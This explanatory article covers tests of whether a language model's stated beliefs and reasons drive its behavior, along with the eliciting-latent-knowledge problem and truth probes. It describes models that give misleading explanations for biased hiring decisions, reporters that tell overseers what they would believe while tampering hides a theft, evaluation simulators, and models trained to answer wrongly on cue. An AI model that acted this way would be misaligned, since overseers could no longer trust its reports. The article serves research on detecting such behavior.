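# Testing whether a language model's stated beliefs drive its behavior

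## Stated beliefs, internal states and behavior

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If someone asks it what it believes, how sure it is, or why it gave a certain answer, its reply usually sounds sensible but may not describe what happened inside the program. To test this, researchers change the prompt, the model's written reasoning, its internal numbers or its trained settings, and check whether what the model says about itself changes along with what it does.

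In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find its way through a maze drawn in text characters. In three of the decisions they looked at closely, the model chose to move into a wall. When asked about the same maze in a separate run, it correctly answered all three times that a wall blocked that direction. The model may have known about the wall when it chose to move, or it may have worked out where the wall was only because it was asked. Its moves and answers are consistent with both explanations.

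### From text to action

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The program cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then reworks the vector at each position. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

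After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. In the maze, that might be 70 percent for LEFT and 20 percent for UP. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Many models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer and becomes input for everything after it. In this setting, an action is text that other software carries out. An answer to "is there a wall on your left?" is also text, and the network produces it through the same output step. However, the design doesn't guarantee that the action and the answer depend on the same internal numbers.

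Researchers who have a model's files can read and edit its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from activations alone. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, such as a run on a prompt with one detail changed, to see how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. Ablation removes a component or a direction from them. Probes only observe, while patching, steering and ablation are interventions, which change one part of the system and leave the rest as it was to see what depends on that part. The difference matters because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's output.

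### Three ways for a report to fail

From here on, a report is anything a model says about its own beliefs, confidence or reasons, whether in an answer, in its chain of thought or in reply to a question. A driving state is an internal state that, if changed, would change what the model does. A report is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the answer or action. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it believes so, and it reports that belief, the report is faithful even though the belief is false.

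Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons, while relying on race or gender. If the model recommends against hiring a woman, partly or wholly because she is a woman, and writes "too little experience", that stated reason can be unfaithful in three ways.

The model may be saying what it does not believe. Its internal states represent her experience as ample, and it writes the opposite.

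Alternatively, her gender may shift the decision without any trace of this reaching the part of the computation that composes the explanation, so the model gives a reason that sounds right. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, deliberately produced something similar. They trained a model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes such as noise or price. In a fresh conversation, they asked the model what weights it used. Partway through training, the weights they inferred from its choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden ones, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with those inferred from its choices. After more training on choices alone, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Follow-up models built on these two stages suggest why. In the models that reported well,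 the parts that mattered most for choosing and for reporting both peaked at layer 38. In those that reported poorly, the peak for choosing was eleven layers higher, perhaps too late for the information to be used in reporting.

People also have trouble reporting why they acted as they did. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked subjects to explain their behavior and had outsiders guess the reasons. The outsiders did as well as the subjects. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* recounts this work and criticizes studies of models for rarely including the same comparison. The criticism is fair, because a model's correct report is weak evidence that it introspected if an outsider could have guessed the reason. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studies the simplest mismatch between stated reasons and behavior by comparing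 the attribute a model names as most important with the one its choices imply.

The last possibility is that the model leaves out a cause. Suppose it says that a candidate's lack of experience affected its decision. She did have little experience, and this did affect the decision, but so did her gender. Because the stated reason is true, checking it cannot reveal the omission, and a tester has to suspect the missing cause beforehand.

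These failures call for different remedies. A better question or a different incentive may elicit an accurate report from a model that misstates its beliefs. Neither will help if the model has no access to what drives its behavior, because it lacks the information to report.

A report can also match behavior by luck. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the match alone and "grounding" for the causal link behind it. A report is grounded if changing the internal property would change the report. A model whose reports match its choices without this link would be, in their terms, a "correct confabulator". Here, faithfulness requires both the match and the link, so the tests have to change something rather than only compare reports with behavior.

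### The basic test

Suppose a model says it avoids risk and then gambles. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible explanations. The model's self-report and behavior may depend on different internal representations. They may depend on the same representation but use it differently. Or the questionnaire and the gambling task may have put the model into different states. Researchers can investigate this by changing a candidate internal state by the same amount in both settings and recording whether the self-report and the behavior each change.

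One test could use 100 mazes, each with a locked door and a key, and a direction in the residual stream that, according to a probe, represents "the door is locked". The model answers whether the door is locked in one set of runs and chooses a move in another. The tester counts the answers and moves, then subtracts the "locked" direction from the activations, at the same layer and strength in both sets, and counts again. The figures in this example are invented.

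| | Says "locked" (of 100) | Goes for the key (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90 | 88 |
| Neither moves | 89 | 87 |
| Only the report moves | 12 | 86 |
| Only the action moves | 91 | 15 |
| Both move | 11 | 14 |

A null result, in which the push changes neither the stated belief nor the behavior, is the hardest of the four results to interpret. The model may not use the direction, even though the probe can read it. The push may also have been too weak, or the model may have relied on a second copy of the information.

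If only the report changes, the state affects what the model says about the door but not how it moves. This pattern is a concern for audits that rely on questionnaires, since a developer could correct the model's answers without changing anything else. If only the action changes, the model still says "locked" while it heads for the door. The state then affects behavior but not the report, as one would expect if the model can't report on the states it uses.

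Each of these counts needs a control, because strong enough interference with a network disrupts everything it does. Testers therefore also add random vectors of the same size. If the random vectors lower the number of reports from 90 to 50, a fall to 12 with the tested vector is much weaker evidence that the vector has a specific effect.

Kocielnik and colleagues found both of the one-sided patterns in real models. They built steering vectors for risk-taking and tested them on four open models, with two questionnaires and two gambling tasks. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-loving people clearly shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted behavior in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a task shifted behavior in all 16 combinations, but shifted questionnaire answers only weakly. Neuropsychologists call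 such a pair of results a double dissociation and have long taken it as a sign of two separate mechanisms. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on agents that keep conclusions they themselves judge unjustified, proposes the same pattern as the best behavioral evidence that an agent holds two attitudes with separate grounds. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. If a vector shifts only reports, reports might simply be easier to shift than behavior, but a second vector with the opposite effect rules that out.

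If the model's stated belief and its behavior both change, that does not prove that a single internal state drives both. The model may have two copies of "the door is locked", one that drives its answers and another that drives its actions.

A steering vector can change a model's report and its action by the same amount even when the two depend on separate copies of a state. Write *x* for the activation, *u* for the direction that the model's answers depend on and *w* for the direction that its moves depend on, both of length 1. The strength of "locked" is the dot product *u·x* in the report and *w·x* in the action. Adding a steering vector *v* with strength α changes the report by α(*u·v*) and the action by α(*w·v*). If a single state serves both, then *u* = *w*, and the two changes are equal for every *v*. If there are separate copies, with *u* and *w* at right angles, the vector *v* =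 (*u* + *w*)/√2 still changes both by about 0.71α, so the result looks the same as it would with a shared state. The vector (*u* − *w*)/√2 reveals the separate copies because it changes the report by +0.71α and the action by −0.71α, which would be impossible if *u* = *w*. Real networks are less tidy than this, but a tester who sees both change should still look for a vector that changes them differently.

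Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that shifted behavior with another, nearly at right angles to it, that shifted questionnaire answers. The combination moved both the same way in 91 percent of cases. When they flipped the sign of the questionnaire vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Testing only the first combination would have made a model's answers and behavior appear consistent.

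When a tester intervenes by changing the prompt, it is especially hard to rule out that the model holds two copies of the information. If the tester redraws the maze with an open door, every copy changes, because every copy derives from the prompt.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a further problem they call causal bypassing, in which an intervention alters a state and, by a separate route, alters the report to match. For example, training a model to gamble might also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking". The model would then describe itself correctly, but its report would not depend on whatever makes it gamble. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people rely on a certain mental shortcut and so correctly guesses that they are relying on it now. They propose using an intervention that has no plausible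 way to produce the correct report except through the state in question, though they acknowledge that what counts as plausible remains a judgment call.

### When a driving state counts as a belief

Many internal states that drive a model's behavior are nothing like beliefs, such as a state that makes it answer in French. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

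A representation is accurate if most of the sentences it marks as true are true, in areas where the model ought to know. We ascribe beliefs partly to explain why a model performs well, and a state that tracks truth badly explains little. But testers need sentences with undisputed answers, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners, so a probe may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Some early probes that did well on plain statements failed when Herrmann and Levinstein added "not" to them.

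Coherence means that the truth values a model assigns to sentences are consistent with each other. A sentence and its negation should get opposite values, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its value. A tester can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not accept both "even" and "odd". The weakness of this test is that the values would also be roughly coherent if they tracked what most Westerners believe instead of what the model believes.

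Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. A model might track truth differently in different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use the methods that work for those subjects to find out its beliefs about a new one.

Use means that the model draws on the representation to decide what to output, as one draws on a belief. In one example, a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The basic test examines this criterion, which is also the hardest to apply because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the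 goal it serves. True beliefs help an honest model tell the truth and a deceptive one deceive, so the same belief can lead to opposite outputs.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behavior changed reliably when they were steered along the directions the probes found. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by what it does.

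### The dispute over ascribing beliefs

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, describes views ranging from thinking it almost obvious that models have beliefs to thinking the idea is a category error. Sceptics often argue that a model only predicts the next token and so knows nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a means to it. A network trained to predict tokens may do the same. This reply weakens the claim that models cannot have beliefs, but it does not show that they do.

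In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. His reason is that people explain one another in these terms and are likely to need them for AI too.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more to the method of searching for beliefs inside the network than to the word "belief". They find the method too fragile, and their main reason is that it cannot rule out rival states such as acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Acceptance guides action, is fairly coherent and can concern any topic, so a state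 could satisfy much of the list above and still not be a belief. Philosophers separate the two by changing the circumstances, since belief follows the evidence even when the practical stakes change, while acceptance shifts with the stakes. Training a probe on sentences labeled "true" and "false" does not test for that difference. Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behavior and vary the conversation, the available tools and the accumulated context.

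Herrmann and Levinstein had argued the opposite in 2024, because they thought models do so little that their behavior reveals less than their internals. Friedman and Duede point out that models now run code, search the web and send e-mail. That leaves much more behavior to observe, which weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's premise.

Behavior alone cannot distinguish all of these failures. Suppose there are three hiring models, one for each failure, and all of them write "too little experience". A tester who swaps the gender on the applications will catch the bias in all three. Varying the experience as well shows whether the stated reason affected the decision at all, which helps identify the model that leaves a cause out. But a model that says what it does not believe and a model that does not know what it uses can make the same decisions and write the same explanations in every case. Promising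 that honesty will have no bad consequences might get the first of these two to confess, but if it stays silent, the tester has learned nothing. Okcu and colleagues likewise argue that testers cannot diagnose why an agent fails from its outputs alone. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that understanding why a model behaves as it does can matter as much as measuring what it does. Friedman and Duede themselves grant that models' self-reports often mislead, and that a model may change its behavior when it detects that it is being observed.

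Their criticism applies most strongly to probes used without a follow-up intervention. It applies less to the basic test, since both of its columns record behavior. But a state that changes report and action together in one maze, at one level of risk, may still be an acceptance that disappears when the stakes rise. Repeating the intervention across contexts would address this, which takes more experiments but no new principle.

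The tests can also be run without settling whether language models have beliefs. Calling something a driving state means only that changing it would change what the model does, and a sceptic about machine belief can accept that. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* similarly argues that its advice to designers of self-correcting agents holds even if the conflicting "attitudes" are merely the outputs of two processes.

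## Training a model to report what it knows

Developers would have less need to test a model's reports if they could train it to report accurately. Training it by rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones requires someone who knows the correct answers, but a model's reports are most useful when it has inferred something that its questioner cannot check. The information a model represents in such cases is its latent knowledge, and researchers call the task of getting the model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

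### The diamond vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's core is a network called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The system searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. The owner may not understand the actions, but can see in the footage whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

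Some sequences produce good footage even though the diamond is lost. A thief might swap it for a fake, or the vault might cover the lens with a picture of it. The footage would look the same, so these sequences would not be rated lower. But to predict the footage accurately, the predictor has to represent what produces it. If it predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a picture covers the lens, then its computation must represent the picture somewhere. The owner needs a report of that representation, which is a driving state because changing it would change the predicted footage.

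Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they can label the correct answers themselves. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. They would hope that the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI tampers in ways nobody can see.

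### Two reporters with the same score

That depends on how the reporter arrives at its answers. The predictor and the owner may describe the world in very different terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks of objects and where they are, such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's description into the owner's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and answers based on where it is. Another, the human simulator, uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

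Here is how the two would answer "Is the diamond still in the room?" in four cases.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture that slips | The picture, then an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
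| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | The diamond | None: nobody can tell | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label in the first three cases, so they have the same loss, and training on those cases doesn't favor either. They differ in the fourth case, where people cannot supply the correct label. If that case ended up in the training data, a person would label it "yes", which would raise the direct translator's loss.

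Labeling errors of this kind favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong. They also point out that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn to translate, it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They think errors are probably the easier part of the problem to solve, because the tie remains even when every label is correct.

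A human simulator can give false answers without any motive to deceive, because it bases them on the predicted footage without using the part of the computation that represents the theft. An owner who relied on it would still have a system that searches for plans people will rate highly, and would get no warning when a plan fools them.

### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works no matter how the predictor represents the world. To find one, they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. They set this high standard because a method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how likely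 it is to fail.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than an observer. A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose this person exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer will do worse in training than the direct translator. But a reporter that imitates a more diligent observer, who checks all hundred, would match the labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

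Adding cameras has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers showing labelers footage from extra cameras that the predictor never has to predict. A human simulator could estimate that footage too, and answer as a person who had seen all the footage would.

Other proposals keep the same labels and penalize some feature of the human simulator. Penalizing complexity could help, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But this penalty may fail for very large predictors. The direct translator may grow more complicated as the predictor's description of the world moves further from the human one, while the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, which stays the same size.

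Christiano and colleagues work this out for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined people in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. To find an object, the direct translator must store its full pattern of cells, while the human simulator only has to store how the object behaves. If the objects are large enough, their patterns can take more space to store than the rules for how they behave, and a penalty on complexity then selects the human simulator.

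This objection applies less strongly to a penalty on computation time. The human simulator has to infer causes from the footage, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But with ten trillion variables in the predictor, the lookup could still take longer than simulating a person. Training questions that require very hard inference might restore the direct translator's advantage, but nobody has a method for writing them. A question about an encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones and did not rule the approach out.

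Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the footage last. The human simulator needs the footage, but the direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has settled where the diamond is, so one could penalize reporters for using late results. This can fail if a careful thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although its fate is still open. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore finish sooner than the direct translator, and it will answer that the diamond is safe even if the thief goes on to steal it.

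Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many cases to find patterns that a person would consider suspicious. Suppose a harmless-looking memory operation often disables the camera. When the vault performs it, the predictor assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault stopping the thief. The direct translator reports these figures and treats the two events as independent. People don't know what the operation does and consider both events equally unlikely, so they regard each as an equally good explanation for an intact diamond. The human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25 percent of cases, a successful defense in about 25 percent, and both in under 1 percent. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6 percent. Penalizing such unexplained correlations would therefore disfavor the human simulator.

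To get around this, a reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious correlations disappear. That seems to require running the enormous predictor many times to find where people's expectations are wrong. But a model twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of these errors, using a small fraction of the computation needed to translate from a predictor a trillion times the size. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive. It is the weakest of their counterexamples, since it needs a mid-sized model that happens to capture the right errors.

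In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and describes counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. One family trains the reporter on answers from increasingly careful evaluators, labels each answer with the evaluator's level, and then asks for an answer at a higher level than any in the training data. The center objects that the reporter may learn only how people produced the data at each level, and could then behave badly at a level nobody reached.

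*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a closely related idea to language models. Developers condition a model on varying levels of oversight quality during training, so that at deployment they can draw on the model's own knowledge of an ideal evaluator. The center's objection applies here too, at least in the worst case, because no ideal evaluator graded the training answers.

In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely give the answer a person would give, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

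### The weather reporter

Each of these counterexamples deals with a particular method. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about the tie. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of variables joined by arrows, to describe training. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions (here, the model's answer) and diamonds for the reward that training maximizes. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows what that variable depends on, and an arrow into a square shows what the model sees before it decides.

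The main example is a model that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, arrows run from the question and each measurement to the model's answer. Arrows also run from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine influences them. No instrument recorded sunshine, and no arrow runs from it to the answer.

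Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for whoever sees it directly, and latent for everyone else. Sunshine is latent for both the model and its developers, though both can guess it from the measurements. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Two parties can also see the same data but differ in what they can infer from it. A drone's operator may be unable to interpret its raw laser measurements, while the drone's software uses them to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

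ELK concerns what is latent for the people asking. Developers cannot base a reward directly on something they do not observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

The diagrams can also represent a change of circumstances, such as reports starting to come from a hotter country, by replacing the probabilities of one or more variables. Friedl and colleagues call a model robustly capable on a set of circumstances if its answers earn the highest expected reward in all of them.

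### Honesty and truthfulness

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. Write *o* for everything the model sees before answering and Pr for the probabilities in its own picture of the world. The answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every other possible value *y′*.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99 percent of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but untrue. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes and overrules a correct call. The second referee's decision is also honest but untrue. The first referee lacked information, while the second misunderstood how the world works.

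Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the model sees enough to determine the correct answer and is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that a model whose answers are close enough to optimal under every change of circumstances must have learned an approximately correct causal picture of its environment. If what the model sees determines the answer, a correct picture gives that answer a probability of 1. Once the model's own picture is close enough to the correct one, it gives the true answer a probability above one half, so the model's best guess is true.

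This holds for almost all environments where the best answer depends on the state of the world and the model's answer does not affect the world in ways that affect its reward.

Rewarding a model for true answers can encourage honesty even when the model is poorly informed. If a referee earns a point for each correct call, and a video review that never errs checks every call, the referee's best policy is always to make the call that seems most probable. The referee may miss points through honest mistakes, but no other policy has a higher expected score.

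Real evaluators make mistakes, and the result depends on whether the model can predict them. If the mistakes are random and fairly rare, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict is still the best guess about the truth, so the reward can still favor honesty. But if the developers call every dry day sunny, and the model can tell from the other measurements that some dry days are overcast, it will earn more reward by saying "sunny" on those days. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the same two conditions on the environment, if the evaluator makes such learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model will be dishonest. It will be an evaluation simulator, their general term for a model that gives the answer its evaluator believes. The human simulator is one example. Their theorem formalizes the 2021 worry about labeling errors.

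### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem concerns a better evaluator, who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer grades it on code simple enough to check reliably, and later someone asks it about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. According to the theorem, if the training method is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

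The proof compares a goal that gives a point for the most probable true answer with one that gives a point for matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right during training, both goals give points for the same answers in training, and any policy that is best for one is best for the other.

A model might pursue the second goal skillfully both in training and outside it. In training it scores as well as any honest model could, so an indifferent method may produce it. By assumption, the evaluator is wrong in some circumstance outside training. There the model gives the evaluator's wrong answer, even though its own picture of the world implies a different one.

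Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 training answers, all correctly, and gives a perfect score to both a fully informed honest model and a simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would give. Because the scores are identical, they can't be used to tell the two models apart. On 100 later questions, 20 of which the evaluator would get wrong, the honest model answers all 100 correctly and the simulator answers 80 correctly.

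### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The theorem shows that a method that meets its conditions *may* produce a simulator, not that it will or how often. Friedl and colleagues summarize their result as covering any feedback-based training that depends only on the model's behavior, but the formal condition is indifference, which they define partly by what the developers know. In practice, training on behavior alone might tend to produce honest models, perhaps because they are simpler, even though the developers could not guarantee this in advance.

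The penalties proposed in 2021 depend on how the reporter works as well as on its answers. If one of them reliably separated the direct translator from the human simulator, the training method would no longer score the two equally, and the theorem would not apply. The case against those penalties therefore still rests on the individual counterexamples. The theorem is also stronger than it looks, because the two reporters tie even without the difficulty of translating between different descriptions, which Christiano and colleagues put at the center of their work. Friedl and colleagues exclude that difficulty by assuming that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and by considering only questions about the values of those variables.

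*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the model's training data. Most text records what somebody said, so a model that imitates text learns to produce what people would say. Bengio and colleagues would convert the data into two kinds of statements, "someone claimed that x" and plain "x", and reserve the plain form for direct measurements, proven results and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. A predictor trained to estimate the probability of every statement, given all the data, could then answer questions about x itself as well as about what people claim. They also want to prevent the consequences of the predictor's answers from influencing its training, which removes the incentive to please an evaluator.

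This proposal is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion step must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. Their formal safety result bounds the chance of producing a dangerous predictor, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers about latent facts. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to an earlier version of the proposal. The tie could return in a new form if the predictor learned to treat the plain form as "what the conversion step would mark as fact", because the data might not distinguish this reading from the intended one for facts that nobody measured.

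The theorem also leaves room for methods that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using them to provide feedback during training. A direct translator and a human simulator can give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently, so inspecting the computation could distinguish them. Experiments that read knowledge from activations rely on this possibility. However, Christiano and colleagues had warned that someone who finds a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room must still rule out that it represents a person's belief that the diamond is there. A single neuron's connections to others might show which it represents. But if the concept is a complicated function of the whole network, a search flexible enough to find it may also be able to construct a convincing imitation from other information.

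## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

The usual tool for reading knowledge from activations is a truth probe, which uses a model's activation on a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. The tester can then compare this estimate with what the model says.

### How to build a truth probe

The tester starts with statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The model processes each one, and the tester records the activation at a chosen layer, often at the statement's last token. Each activation gets the label 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a direction *θ* and an offset *b* that bring

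p(*x*) = σ(*θ·x* + *b*)

as close as possible to the labels. Here *x* is the activation, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A simpler method, difference in means, sets *θ* to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Neither changes the model itself.

Testers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so its scores are closely related to truth, but reversed.

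The labels are the weak point of this method, because people can only label what they can check.

### Searching without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a rule of logic instead of labels. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question, and few features of a text other than truth follow that pattern. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that follows it.

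For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record an activation for each. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so a probe could simply detect the word. To prevent this, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all questions:

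L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
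| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

CCS needs no labels because its loss formula doesn't use the correct answers. For the same reason, a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong, as the top two rows show. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings was more accurate on the test questions.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, averaged 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82 percent. The model's activations seemed to still encode correct answers that it had stopped giving. However, a footnote reports that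 correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie.

The following year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that every CCS probe has the same loss as some other, arbitrary probe (recounted in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it does not. Its loss would be zero, although it has nothing to do with truth. In Farquhar's experiments, methods like CCS failed to detect truth when another feature was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) connects this to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts. CCS assumes, perhaps wrongly, that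 the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

### Alice and Bob

Testing whether probes can recover what a model knows but does not say requires models that give wrong answers in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight open models on each of twelve sets of two-answer questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "12 + 34 = 46" false and "12 + 34 = 56" true. In another set, Bob places every city east of Greenwich in the northern hemisphere.

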